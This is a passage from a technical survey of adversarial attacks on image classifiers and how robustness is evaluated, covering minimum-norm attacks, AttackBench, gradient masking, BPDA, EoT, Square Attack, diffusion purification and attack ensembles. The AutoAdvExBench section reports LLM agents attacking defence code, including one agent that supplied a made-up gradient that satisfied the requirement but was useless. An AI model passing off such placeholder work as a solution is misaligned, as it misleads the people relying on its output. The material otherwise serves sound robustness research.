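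If γ = 0.05 and the boundary is 0.4 away in the current direction, a perturbation of size 0.418 succeeds. The attack then shrinks it to 0.397, which fails, and grows it to 0.417, which succeeds. One decrease and one increase multiply the size by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful sizes fall by 0.25% every two steps and reach 0.401 after 34 steps. The attack can keep improving the direction during these steps.

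DDN found perturbations about as small as Carlini–Wagner's in roughly a hundredth of the iterations. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes and Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours. This made DDN fast enough for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 model trained on DDN examples kept 67.6% accuracy under L2 attacks with ε = 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. That network was trained against L∞ perturbations, so the comparison favours DDN.

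DDN works only for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduced FMN (fast minimum-norm), which extends the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. FMN alternates between two steps (*HO-FMN*, 2024). One changes the perturbation to make an error more likely within the current ε, and the other lowers ε for as long as the image remains adversarial. FMN starts with δ = 0 and an infinite ε, so ε doesn't constrain the first steps. In Pintor's tests, FMN found smaller perturbations than earlier L0, L1 and L∞ attacks, in less time, and perturbations of about the same size as those of earlier attacks in L2.

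### Projection onto a straightened boundary: FAB

FAB (fast adaptive boundary), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, has neither a weight nor a step size. At each iteration it pretends that the logits are linear functions of the image, so that the boundary between the correct class and each wrong class i is flat. The distance from the current point to that flat boundary is

|z_y − zᵢ| / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓzᵢ‖_q

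For L2 attacks, the denominator is the L2 norm of the gradient difference. For L∞ it is the L1 norm, and for L1 it is the largest absolute entry. If the correct class's logit leads by 1.2 and the gradient difference has an L2 norm of 4, the estimated L2 distance is 0.3. Multiplying all logits by ten changes neither the estimate nor the attack.

FAB picks the class with the nearest boundary and projects both the current point and the original image onto that boundary. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, pushed slightly past the boundary. Including the original image's projection pulls the search back towards the original. Whenever FAB reaches a misclassified point, it also moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. The older attack DeepFool projects only the current point and stops at the first misclassified point it finds, which may be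 far from the nearest one.

### Auto-PGD without a fixed ε, and an attack for L0

Auto-PGD can find a smallest perturbation through repeated runs with different values of ε. APGD-min, a version by Scionis and colleagues, needs only one run. It sets the first radius with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like FAB's. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. Otherwise it grows. These adjustments get smaller as the run goes on. The step size is proportional to the radius, because a step that suits a radius of 1 would be far too long for a radius of 0.1. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, APGD-min halves its step and restarts from the smallest adversarial perturbation instead of the point with the highest loss.

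L0 needs a different approach because the number of changed values moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. σ-zero replaces this count with the smooth sum Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ). With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to the sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack minimizes this sum together with a misclassification loss, and after each step it sets changes below a cut-off to zero. The cut-off rises after a success and falls after a failure, much as DDN adjusts its radius.

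### Queries instead of iterations

An iteration of one attack can take several times as much computation as an iteration of another. DDN makes one forward and one backward pass per step. FAB needs a gradient for every wrong class, Carlini–Wagner repeats its whole optimisation for each trade-off weight it tries, and restarts or targeted runs multiply the total. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) also found versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner that waste passes by computing the gradients of two logits separately and subtracting them, although a single backward pass through the difference gives the same answer.

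They counted the passes per image for many attacks. These are five of their results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under L2, with the name of the software library in brackets:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD (original code) | 693 | 645 | 97.5% |
| DDN (AdvLib) | 999 | 999 | 96.3% |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 360 | 1,619 | 95.6% |
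| Carlini–Wagner (ART) | 476 | 1,523 | 68.8% |
| DeepFool (original code) | 3 | 19 | 50.0% |

The last column gives a score for how small the perturbations are, where 100% means the smallest that any attack found. FAB's counts are consistent with about 180 iterations, each using two forward passes and nine backward passes (one for each wrong class). At that rate, 100 iterations of FAB would take about 1,100 queries, compared with 200 for DDN.

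Running time is a less reliable measure of an attack's computation than the number of queries. On the same model, the original code for targeted Auto-PGD took 642 seconds and AdvLib's version took 184, although their query counts differed by only 6%. AdvLib was probably faster mainly because it can use a different ε for each image in a batch, which the other libraries cannot do.

How attacks rank can also depend on how many gradient computations the comparison allows. Maho and colleagues compared PGD, Carlini–Wagner and BP, an attack that quickly finds any error and then reduces the perturbation while keeping the image adversarial. They searched for the best settings for each image. All three attacks reached the same half-distortion when given enough gradient computations, but BP needed fewer, so it would have ranked first only if the comparison had stopped early.

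### How AttackBench equalises the cost

Cinà and colleagues test every attack on the same models and images, with at most 2,000 queries per image. Forward and backward passes each count as a query, so an attack that uses one of each per step can run for at most 1,000 steps.

A wrapper around the model enforces the limit without any edits to the attacks. It passes inputs and outputs through unchanged and counts every forward and backward pass. After 2,000 queries on an image, it returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code can keep running without crashing but makes no further progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest adversarial perturbation found, which is useful because many implementations return only their last point.

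Fixed-budget attacks do not search for small perturbations, so the benchmark runs each of them ten times per image with different values of ε. It shortens the runs to keep the total within 2,000 queries, which leaves 100 steps per run for PGD. Under L∞, the first ε is 1/255. The benchmark doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that works, and then repeatedly tries the midpoint. If the smallest ε that works for an image is 10/255, the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and succeeds at 16/255. The five remaining runs narrow the gap between 8/255 and 16/255 to 0.25/255.

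The attacks keep their default settings except for the number of steps, so the results show how they perform as most people would run them, which may differ from what an expert could achieve. In principle, the limit affects Carlini–Wagner most, because most implementations default to 10,000 steps and several runs to find c. AdvLib's shortened version still scored 94.4% on the model in the table above.

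### The optimality score

To score an attack on a model, Cinà and colleagues first build a frontier. For each image they take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found, and these distances give the lowest curve that the pool can produce. The score is

optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

where A is the area under the attack's own curve, A* the area under the frontier, and ρ(0) the accuracy on unaltered images. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀, which Scionis and colleagues set to the size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded. An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ thus scores 0, and one that matches the best distance on every image scores 1.

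Suppose the attack on the five images is attack A, and attack B finds distances of 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5 on the same images. The best distances from the two attacks are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1, so the frontier has an area of 0.46 and ε₀ is 1.1. The maximum area is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Attack A scores (0.88 − 0.48)/(0.88 − 0.46) = 95%. Attack B has an area of 0.52, because its distance of 1.5 counts only up to 1.1, and scores 86%. At ε = 0.5, both attacks give a robust accuracy of 40%, so they would have tied in a fixed-budget comparison. At ε = 0.65, attack B would have looked stronger.

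The score depends on which attacks are in the pool. Suppose somebody adds an attack C with distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The frontier drops to an area of 0.34, ε₀ becomes 0.9, and attack A's score falls from 95% to 74%, although A has not changed. Scores from pools with different attacks are therefore not comparable. A score near 100% means that no other attack in the pool did much better, but all of them could still be far from the true minimum, especially if they share a weakness.

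### Which attacks lead

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting each norm separately. They used five CIFAR-10 models with all 10,000 test images, and four ImageNet models with 5,000 images and the 35 more promising implementations. (They give the total as 815 configurations, but their breakdown, 510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet, adds up to 650.) These attacks had the highest average optimality:

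| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2%, Auto-PGD 90.9% | Auto-PGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| L2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1% |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5% | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD and FMN 98.2% |

Only L0 has a clear winner. In the other norms, the leaders are within about two points of each other. Auto-PGD does very well for an attack designed for a fixed ε. Even the basic iterative method of 2016, with the same search over ε, reached 94.6% under L∞ on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the leading attacks set the length of a step independently of the length of the gradient, and the first-place attacks all reduce their step size during the run.

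Rony, Pintor and Cinà each helped to develop one of the attacks that do well here (DDN, FMN and σ-zero respectively), and Rony maintains AdvLib, which has many of the best implementations. Default settings and public code make deliberate bias unlikely, but researchers know their own attacks best. Auto-PGD, which none of them designed, also did well in the same tests, which gives the results independent support.

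The averages also hide large differences between models. FAB is missing from the top five under L2 because it scored 1.2% on one model, which Cinà and colleagues included because it was designed to obscure its gradients. The errors FAB found on that model were much too far from the original images. On the other four models it averaged 94.0%, against 95.3% for DDN. ALMA scored above 98% on two CIFAR-10 models under L2, beating DDN on both, but only 62.5% and 37.6% on two others. No attack averaged 100% in any norm, so running several and keeping the smallest distance found for each image gives a lower curve than any one of them.

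### Differences between implementations

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version about 26%. By default, ART's version runs from five different starting points, while the original runs from one. Under a query limit, the restarts use up the queries at one value of ε and leave too few to try smaller values. ART's default would do less harm in an ordinary test at a fixed ε, where restarts can help.

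On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 95.9% under L2 and 97% under L∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, which is DLR in AdvLib and cross-entropy in the original. The loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the same two implementations scored within about three points of each other on four of the five CIFAR-10 models under L2, and the original was ahead on three of those four.

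Cinà and colleagues also list five programming errors:

- The original code for BB, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary, crashes when its starting points are not misclassified.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if a label equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes under L1, because the code has no case for that norm.
- JSMA in ART, an L0 attack that changes a few influential pixels, has no untargeted version.
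- FMN in Foolbox crashes under L0 during the projection.

The fourth is more a missing feature than an error. The other four stop the program, so a user will notice them. Faults that let an attack finish but report too few successes are harder to spot. On every CIFAR-10 model in the detailed L2 results, Auto-PGD from TorchAttacks made one forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, about the share of images that such a model gets wrong without any attack. Its listed optimality on that model is 66.2%, which the formula cannot produce for an attack that finds nothing, so the scores near the bottom of the ranking need checking too.

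## When gradients mislead the attacker

The Auto-PGD code that never computed a gradient produced a high accuracy figure because of a programming error. A correctly written attack can fail in much the same way if the model's gradients do not point towards inputs it misclassifies, a problem called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by searching in another way.

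### How a defence spoils the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change to the image has no effect on the logits. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. But raising a value from 0.53 to 0.56, which a bound of 8/255 allows, changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. The attacker can therefore change a classifier input by 0.1, about three times as much as without the defence.

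In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three causes of masking that designers build into their defences:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding and other non-differentiable operations cause them, and so does numerical instability, as when very large logits round a gradient to zero.
- Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices at test time. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be a poor guide to the next.
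- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from processing the input in many successive stages. The chain rule multiplies the stages' derivatives together, so a hundred stages that each shrink the signal by 10% leave 0.003% of it.

Their remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If g(x) is close to x, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which gives

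∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, the attack computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5 and uses it to update the pixel value 0.53. This makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

Athalye and colleagues tried their methods on nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The accuracies of three of them show how large the errors were:

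| Defence | What it does before classifying | Reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations, ImageNet | Compresses the image or rebuilds it, for example from patches of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Moves the image towards ones that a generative model considers more probable | 46% | 9% |

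The 32.8% is a share of the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, was the one partially broken, with the attack succeeding on 45% of images. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, one of them by Mądry and colleagues.

### Warning signs

An attack with useful gradients and enough steps should never lose to one that has less information or less freedom. Athalye and colleagues list five results that break this rule:

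- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling inside the ball, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

Tests with large ε are easy to run, and their results are hard to dismiss. Under an L∞ bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and the model must give all of them the same label. With ten classes of equal size, the model's true accuracy under this bound is at most 10%, so an attack that leaves it at 40% has failed.

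PGD can also do worse than FGSM because its steps are very short, even when the model's gradients are good, as in the cybersecurity tests described earlier. The reported accuracy is then too high as well, but a longer step fixes it. Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises work that found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some choices of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

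A model that shows none of the five signs may still have masked gradients. Most of the signs compare one attack with another, and two attacks that both fail can still rank in the expected order. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject noise into the network.

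### Square Attack

An attack that never uses a gradient is a useful check, provided it is strong. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built one from random search. It needs only the model's class scores. Under an L∞ bound it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change every colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
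3. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random, and set the change to that value throughout the square.
4. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and run the model once.
5. Keep the new image if the correct class's lead over the best wrong class is smaller than before. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the model errs or the queries run out.

The attack keeps a new square only if it reduces the correct class's lead. If the lead is 2.1, a square that reduces it to 1.8 is kept and one that increases it to 2.4 is discarded. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, which is 50 pixels on a side for a 224 × 224 image and 7 for CIFAR-10, and they shrink during the attack, which serves the same purpose as decreasing a step size. With a budget of 10,000 iterations, the area halves after 10, 50 and 200 iterations and five more times after that, until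 the side is 3 pixels on the larger image and 1 on the smaller.

Except where clipping interferes, every pixel value stays at one of its two limits, where successful L∞ perturbations usually lie. The squares suit convolutional networks because each filter processes a small block of neighbouring pixels. On an undefended ImageNet model, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries, compared with 73 for squares with one sign per channel. The stripes also help. The median for the VGG-16 network was one query, so the starting pattern alone fooled it on at least half of the images. These tests used ε = 0.05, more than three times the usual 4/255.

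The L2 version needs a different update because all pixels share one budget. The attack picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed budget to add a pattern in the other. This pattern has two strong centres of opposite sign that fade outwards. The perturbation's L2 norm is always exactly ε before clipping.

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran this version on the digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, who had trained them against L∞ perturbations. The table gives robust accuracy under L2 attacks:

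| ε | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, a single run of PGD gives 69.2% robust accuracy for a model that is almost never robust. Accuracy falls sharply with restarts, which hints that something is wrong, but it is still 34 points too high after a hundred runs. Attacks that avoid gradients can also fail. SignHunter, another black-box attack, left accuracy at 94.9% because its L2 version tries only perturbations that change every value by the same amount.

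Square Attack can also save computation. Against logit squeezing, a defence that keeps the logits small, PGD reduced accuracy on digits to 70.6% in one run and to 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack, limited to 20,000 queries, reduced it to 2.6%. Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack as its only attack that does not depend on gradients.

### Access and query budgets

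Black-box attacks differ in what the attacker can see, and this largely determines how many queries they need. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compare 29 attacks that query the target and 30 that do not, and divide them as follows:

| Type | What the attacker sees | How it searches | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | All the class scores | Starts near the original and reduces the correct class's lead | Often tens to thousands per image; 10,000 is a common limit |
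| Decision-based | Only the predicted class | Starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | Often thousands, because each answer carries so little information |
| Transfer | Nothing about the target | Runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and reuses the result | None during the search |

Transfer works because models trained for the same task often share errors. Many score-based attacks estimate the gradient from differences between scores, so a defence that flattens the scores can hide the gradient from these attacks too.

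The success of these attacks depends heavily on ε. Square Attack succeeded on 31% of the test images at ε = 1/255. At 32/255 it succeeded on all of them, as did every other score-based attack except NES, which estimates gradients from noisy samples and reached 79%. Results at 32/255 are therefore little help in ranking the attacks. Attacks that used a substitute model to guide their queries to the target did best at every ε and at almost any number of queries.

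The ranking of transfer attacks changes with ε. Attacks designed to erase the features of the true class, rather than just raise the loss, do much worse than the others when ε is small and much better when it is large, because erasing a recognisable feature takes a larger perturbation.

More queries help score-based attacks until they succeed on nearly every image. Decision-based attacks start with an adversarial image, so Zheng and colleagues measured how quickly its distance from the original falls. Transfer attacks run their iterations on the substitute model, and most gained nothing after 50. Several that use momentum peaked after 10 iterations and then got worse, because old gradients kept accumulating in the update. Reducing the step size reversed most of this decline.

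Some images, mostly those far from the decision boundary, resist every query-based attack or require thousands of queries. An evaluation that stops a black-box attack after a few hundred queries counts these images as robust. It can also hide a sign that a white-box attack is failing, because the black-box attack may not have enough queries to outperform it.

### Models that make random choices

For a model that transforms its input at random, the attacker can maximise the average loss over those random choices. This method is called Expectation over Transformation (EoT). If t₁, …, t_K are K random draws of the transformation, each step uses

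(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(tₖ(x + δ)), y)

Averaging matters because the noise in a gradient estimate can be much larger than the true gradient. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and each draw adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A sign step based on one draw moves in the right direction 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

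The computation grows in proportion to K. A 100-step attack takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes per image on an ordinary model, and 2,000 of each with K = 20, before any restarts. This gives designers a reason to test with few draws or none. The designers of one random defence, which drops some of the network's internal activations, had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step, fixed a division by numbers close to zero, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. The designers of the random resizing defence had called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible", but EoT carried out such an attack by sampling new patterns at every step.

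Success also needs a new definition, since the model may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose a model classifies a perturbed image correctly 19 times out of 20. An attack that checks the image 100 times and stops at the first error has a 99% chance of reporting success, which understates the model's robustness. For some results, Athalye and colleagues used a much stricter criterion and counted a success only if the model erred ten times out of ten. The random resizing defence still had an accuracy of 0.0%.

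Randomness in a model causes the most trouble for minimum-norm attacks, which stop just past the decision boundary. The boundary moves from one run to the next, so the model misclassifies a point on its average position only about half the time. If a test requires misclassification in ten runs out of ten, such a point passes about once in a thousand tries. Decision-based attacks have the same difficulty because they follow the boundary. Fixed-budget attacks can go far enough past the boundary that its small movements don't matter. In Square Attack, one lucky run of the model can make a useless square look like a large improvement, and the attack then rejects real improvements that don't match it.

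### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

The attacks in a fixed suite are older than most of the defences they test, so a new defence may contain an operation that none of them can handle. If its designers keep changing the defence until it has high robust accuracy against the suite, they may end up selecting for such an operation. Running the suite again with more steps would not help. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is finished. The attacker works out which part of the defence is stopping the search and rewrites the attack to get around it, using BPDA, EoT, a new loss or any other method that stays within the perturbation bound.

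Thermometer encoding, a well-documented case, is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, its designers wrote a special attack for discrete inputs, used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. In their own results, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, which was a sign of trouble because a black-box attack had beaten the white-box one.

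Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding on the forward pass. On the backward pass they replaced each sudden jump with a ramp, as if raising a pixel value raised the encoding gradually. They reproduced the 80% accuracy with the designers' attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model worse, probably by weakening the attack that supplied the training examples.

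Designing an adaptive attack takes judgement, so two experts may write attacks of very different strength for the same defence. The result is still only an upper bound on the defence's robustness. Athalye and colleagues point out that making a model ten times slower to attack does not make it more robust.

### Purification defences

A purification defence cleans the image with a generative model before classifying it. PixelDefend was an early example. Most recent ones use diffusion models, which add random noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps. Together the steps and the noise cause nearly every difficulty described so far. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and large randomness as the reasons AutoAttack fails on such defences. Memory use is high because computing an exact gradient requires the intermediate results of every step.

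For some years most designers avoided the problem with BPDA, treating the whole purifier as the identity function. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this practice, reporting that designers considered it the strongest available white-box attack. The identity is a fair approximation of blurring or JPEG compression, which leave an image nearly unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), it works badly for a diffusion purifier because the purifier makes large structured changes even to clean images, so the approximate gradient bears little relation to the real one.

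DiffPure, the best-known of these defences, was introduced with a better test, which estimated the gradient using a numerical method that needs less memory. Later work found that this test was also flawed, as *ADBM* (2024) recounts. One replacement saves only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest, which takes more time but less memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) continues this work with exact gradients and controlled handling of the randomness.

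Robustness estimates for CIFAR-10 fell as the gradients improved. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, still list DiffPure at 71.29% under AutoAttack-rand, the version of AutoAttack for random models. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 46.84% for diffusion purification under PGD with EoT and full gradients, and another of 16.8% when the attacker also controls the randomness. A real attacker usually cannot know which random numbers the defence will draw, so the two estimates measure different things. But the lower one suggests that much of the 46.84% comes from unpredictability, and that the purified images themselves are still easy to misclassify.

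According to Talluri's summary, a 2025 attack called DiffBreak showed that earlier tests had used wrong gradients and purified each image only once, and that the defence still failed when it took a majority vote over several purifications. Because diffusion models are good at removing fine noise, one version of the attack makes smooth, large-scale changes and limits them by perceptual similarity. In the tests reported in *TARO* (2026), this version reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. That figure is not comparable with 46.84% because the attack has no ordinary norm bound.

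*TARO* also reports that a purifier called AAOpt, which optimises the image instead of simply denoising it, kept 85.41% under the same attack, and that TARO's own method did better. Both results deserve caution because DiffBreak was designed for standard diffusion purifiers, and an attack designed around the optimisation might do much better.

Simple purifiers still appear effective when tested against an attacker who does not know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences on images of web-shop pages like those an AI agent would read. When the attacker did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. An adaptive attack, which used BPDA for the compression and averaged over two draws of the noise per step, reduced accuracy to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively. The test was small, but for each defence the uncertainty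 intervals under the two attacks do not overlap.

### Automated attacks on published defences

A suite could include adaptive attacks if a program could write them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how close language models had come to doing so. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 from a self-study course, which are real defences rewritten to be easy to read. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

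General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. A specialised agent, which worked through the attack in four stages, did better. The best model on the published code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

Twenty attempts ended before the agent had a working model, often because of complicated image processing in plain Python. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version does not contain. These failures are software problems and have little to do with robustness.

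The later failures are more directly related to masking. In one case the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a block of code and supplied a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which met the requirement for a gradient but was useless for an attack. When obfuscated gradients caused PGD to fail, the agent never found a fix. It could run a standard attack but could not yet tell why one was failing, which is the main skill an adaptive attack needs.

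Clean code made a great difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises (75%). The newer model broke only 13 of them, but it broke 11 of the 51 published defences (about 21%), far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the published defences. All of these figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the figures are probably a poor guide to what a current one could do. Cost was already no obstacle, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

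### An oscillatory defence

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues proposed a defence that uses neither adversarial training nor purification. Its network contains groups of coupled oscillators, each represented by a direction on a circle, which pull their neighbours towards a consistent pattern over several updates. The researchers first trained the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify images. The oscillators start in random states even at test time, and the model processes each image iteratively, so its gradients may be masked.

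They tested it far more thoroughly than the 2018 designers had tested theirs. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 under L∞, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack-rand, 20 draws per step | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 5 draws per step | 76.10% |
| PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

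Several of these results are evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps, so the gradients carry some information. Square Attack is weaker than the white-box attacks, and Habibi and colleagues rightly say that a stronger Square Attack would be a classic sign of masking. AutoAttack-rand also reduced accuracy to nearly zero on closely related networks whose oscillators moved in four dimensions instead of two.

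The last row shows a problem, because an attacker with no access to the oscillatory model lowered its accuracy six points more than AutoAttack-rand did with full access. Thermometer encoding showed the same warning sign. It also appears here under L2, where transferred examples left accuracy at 78.52% and PGD left it at 82.11%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the 76.63% figure further, and they do not treat it as the worst case. Their headline result still uses it, although their own tests put robust accuracy at 70.59% or less. That is slightly below the 71.29% for DiffPure, which they claim to beat by more than five points, and other researchers have since lowered estimates for diffusion purification to about 47%.

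Gradient masking looks more likely when the model is compared with the same oscillatory network without predictive training. That network's accuracy was 64.98% under AutoAttack-rand and 67.05% on transferred examples, and white-box accuracy is normally the lower of the two. Predictive training raised AutoAttack-rand accuracy by 11.65 points but transfer accuracy by only 3.54. The two gains should have been closer if the training had simply made the model more robust. One explanation is that most of the extra white-box accuracy comes from gradients that are harder to follow.

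Habibi and colleagues varied the number of steps but not ε, so readers can't tell whether accuracy falls to zero under a very large bound. They also did not vary the number of random draws for a fixed attack. Two runs listed with identical settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, which suggests unstable training or an unrecorded difference between the runs.

They also trained a version whose oscillators start in fixed states. It scored 76.81% under the protocol for random models, so the random starting states evidently don't cause the high score. The fixed version would be the better one to attack next, since it needs no averaging and can be tested with all of standard AutoAttack, including the targeted losses and Square Attack. An adaptive attacker could also start PGD from the transferred examples that already succeed, or craft new ones on the network without predictive training, which is much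 more similar to the target than a ResNet-50 is.

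## Combining attacks into an ensemble

No attack is the strongest on every model, and two attacks that break the same number of images often break different ones. An ensemble runs several attacks on the same images, within the same bound, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

### The worst case for each input

Let sₐ(x) be 1 if the model misclassifies image x after attack a, and 0 if it still classifies it correctly. The ensemble's robust accuracy on n images is

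(1/n) · Σₓ ( 1 − maxₐ sₐ(x) )

The maximum is inside the sum, so each image gets its own worst case. Suppose three attacks give these results on five images that the model classifies correctly when they are unaltered:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken | Broken | Correct | Broken |
| 2 | Broken | Correct | Correct | Broken |
| 3 | Correct | Broken | Correct | Broken |
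| 4 | Correct | Correct | Broken | Broken |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The best single attack leaves a robust accuracy of 60%, and the ensemble leaves 20%. C is the weakest of the three attacks, but it is the only one that breaks image 4. Replacing C with an attack that breaks images 1 and 2 would raise the ensemble's robust accuracy to 40%, even though the new attack would be as strong as A on its own.

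An ensemble's result depends on how far its members' successes overlap, so it cannot be calculated from their averages alone. Three attacks that individually reduce a model's accuracy to 60%, 60% and 80% could together reduce it to anything from 0% to 60%. A tester therefore has to record each attack's result on each image. With minimum-norm attacks, the worst case for an image is the smallest distance that any member finds.

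When a model makes random choices, a single error may be due to chance. For such models, Croce and Hein select the example for each image that the model misclassified most often in five runs, then measure the model's accuracy on the selected examples.

### Cascades

Once one attack has broken an image, running the others on it cannot change the result. A cascade runs the attacks in a fixed order and passes only the unbroken images on to the next attack. Its average cost per image is

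r₀c₁ + r₁c₂ + r₂c₃ + …

where cᵢ is the number of queries that attack i spends on an image, and rᵢ is the share of images still unbroken after the first i attacks.

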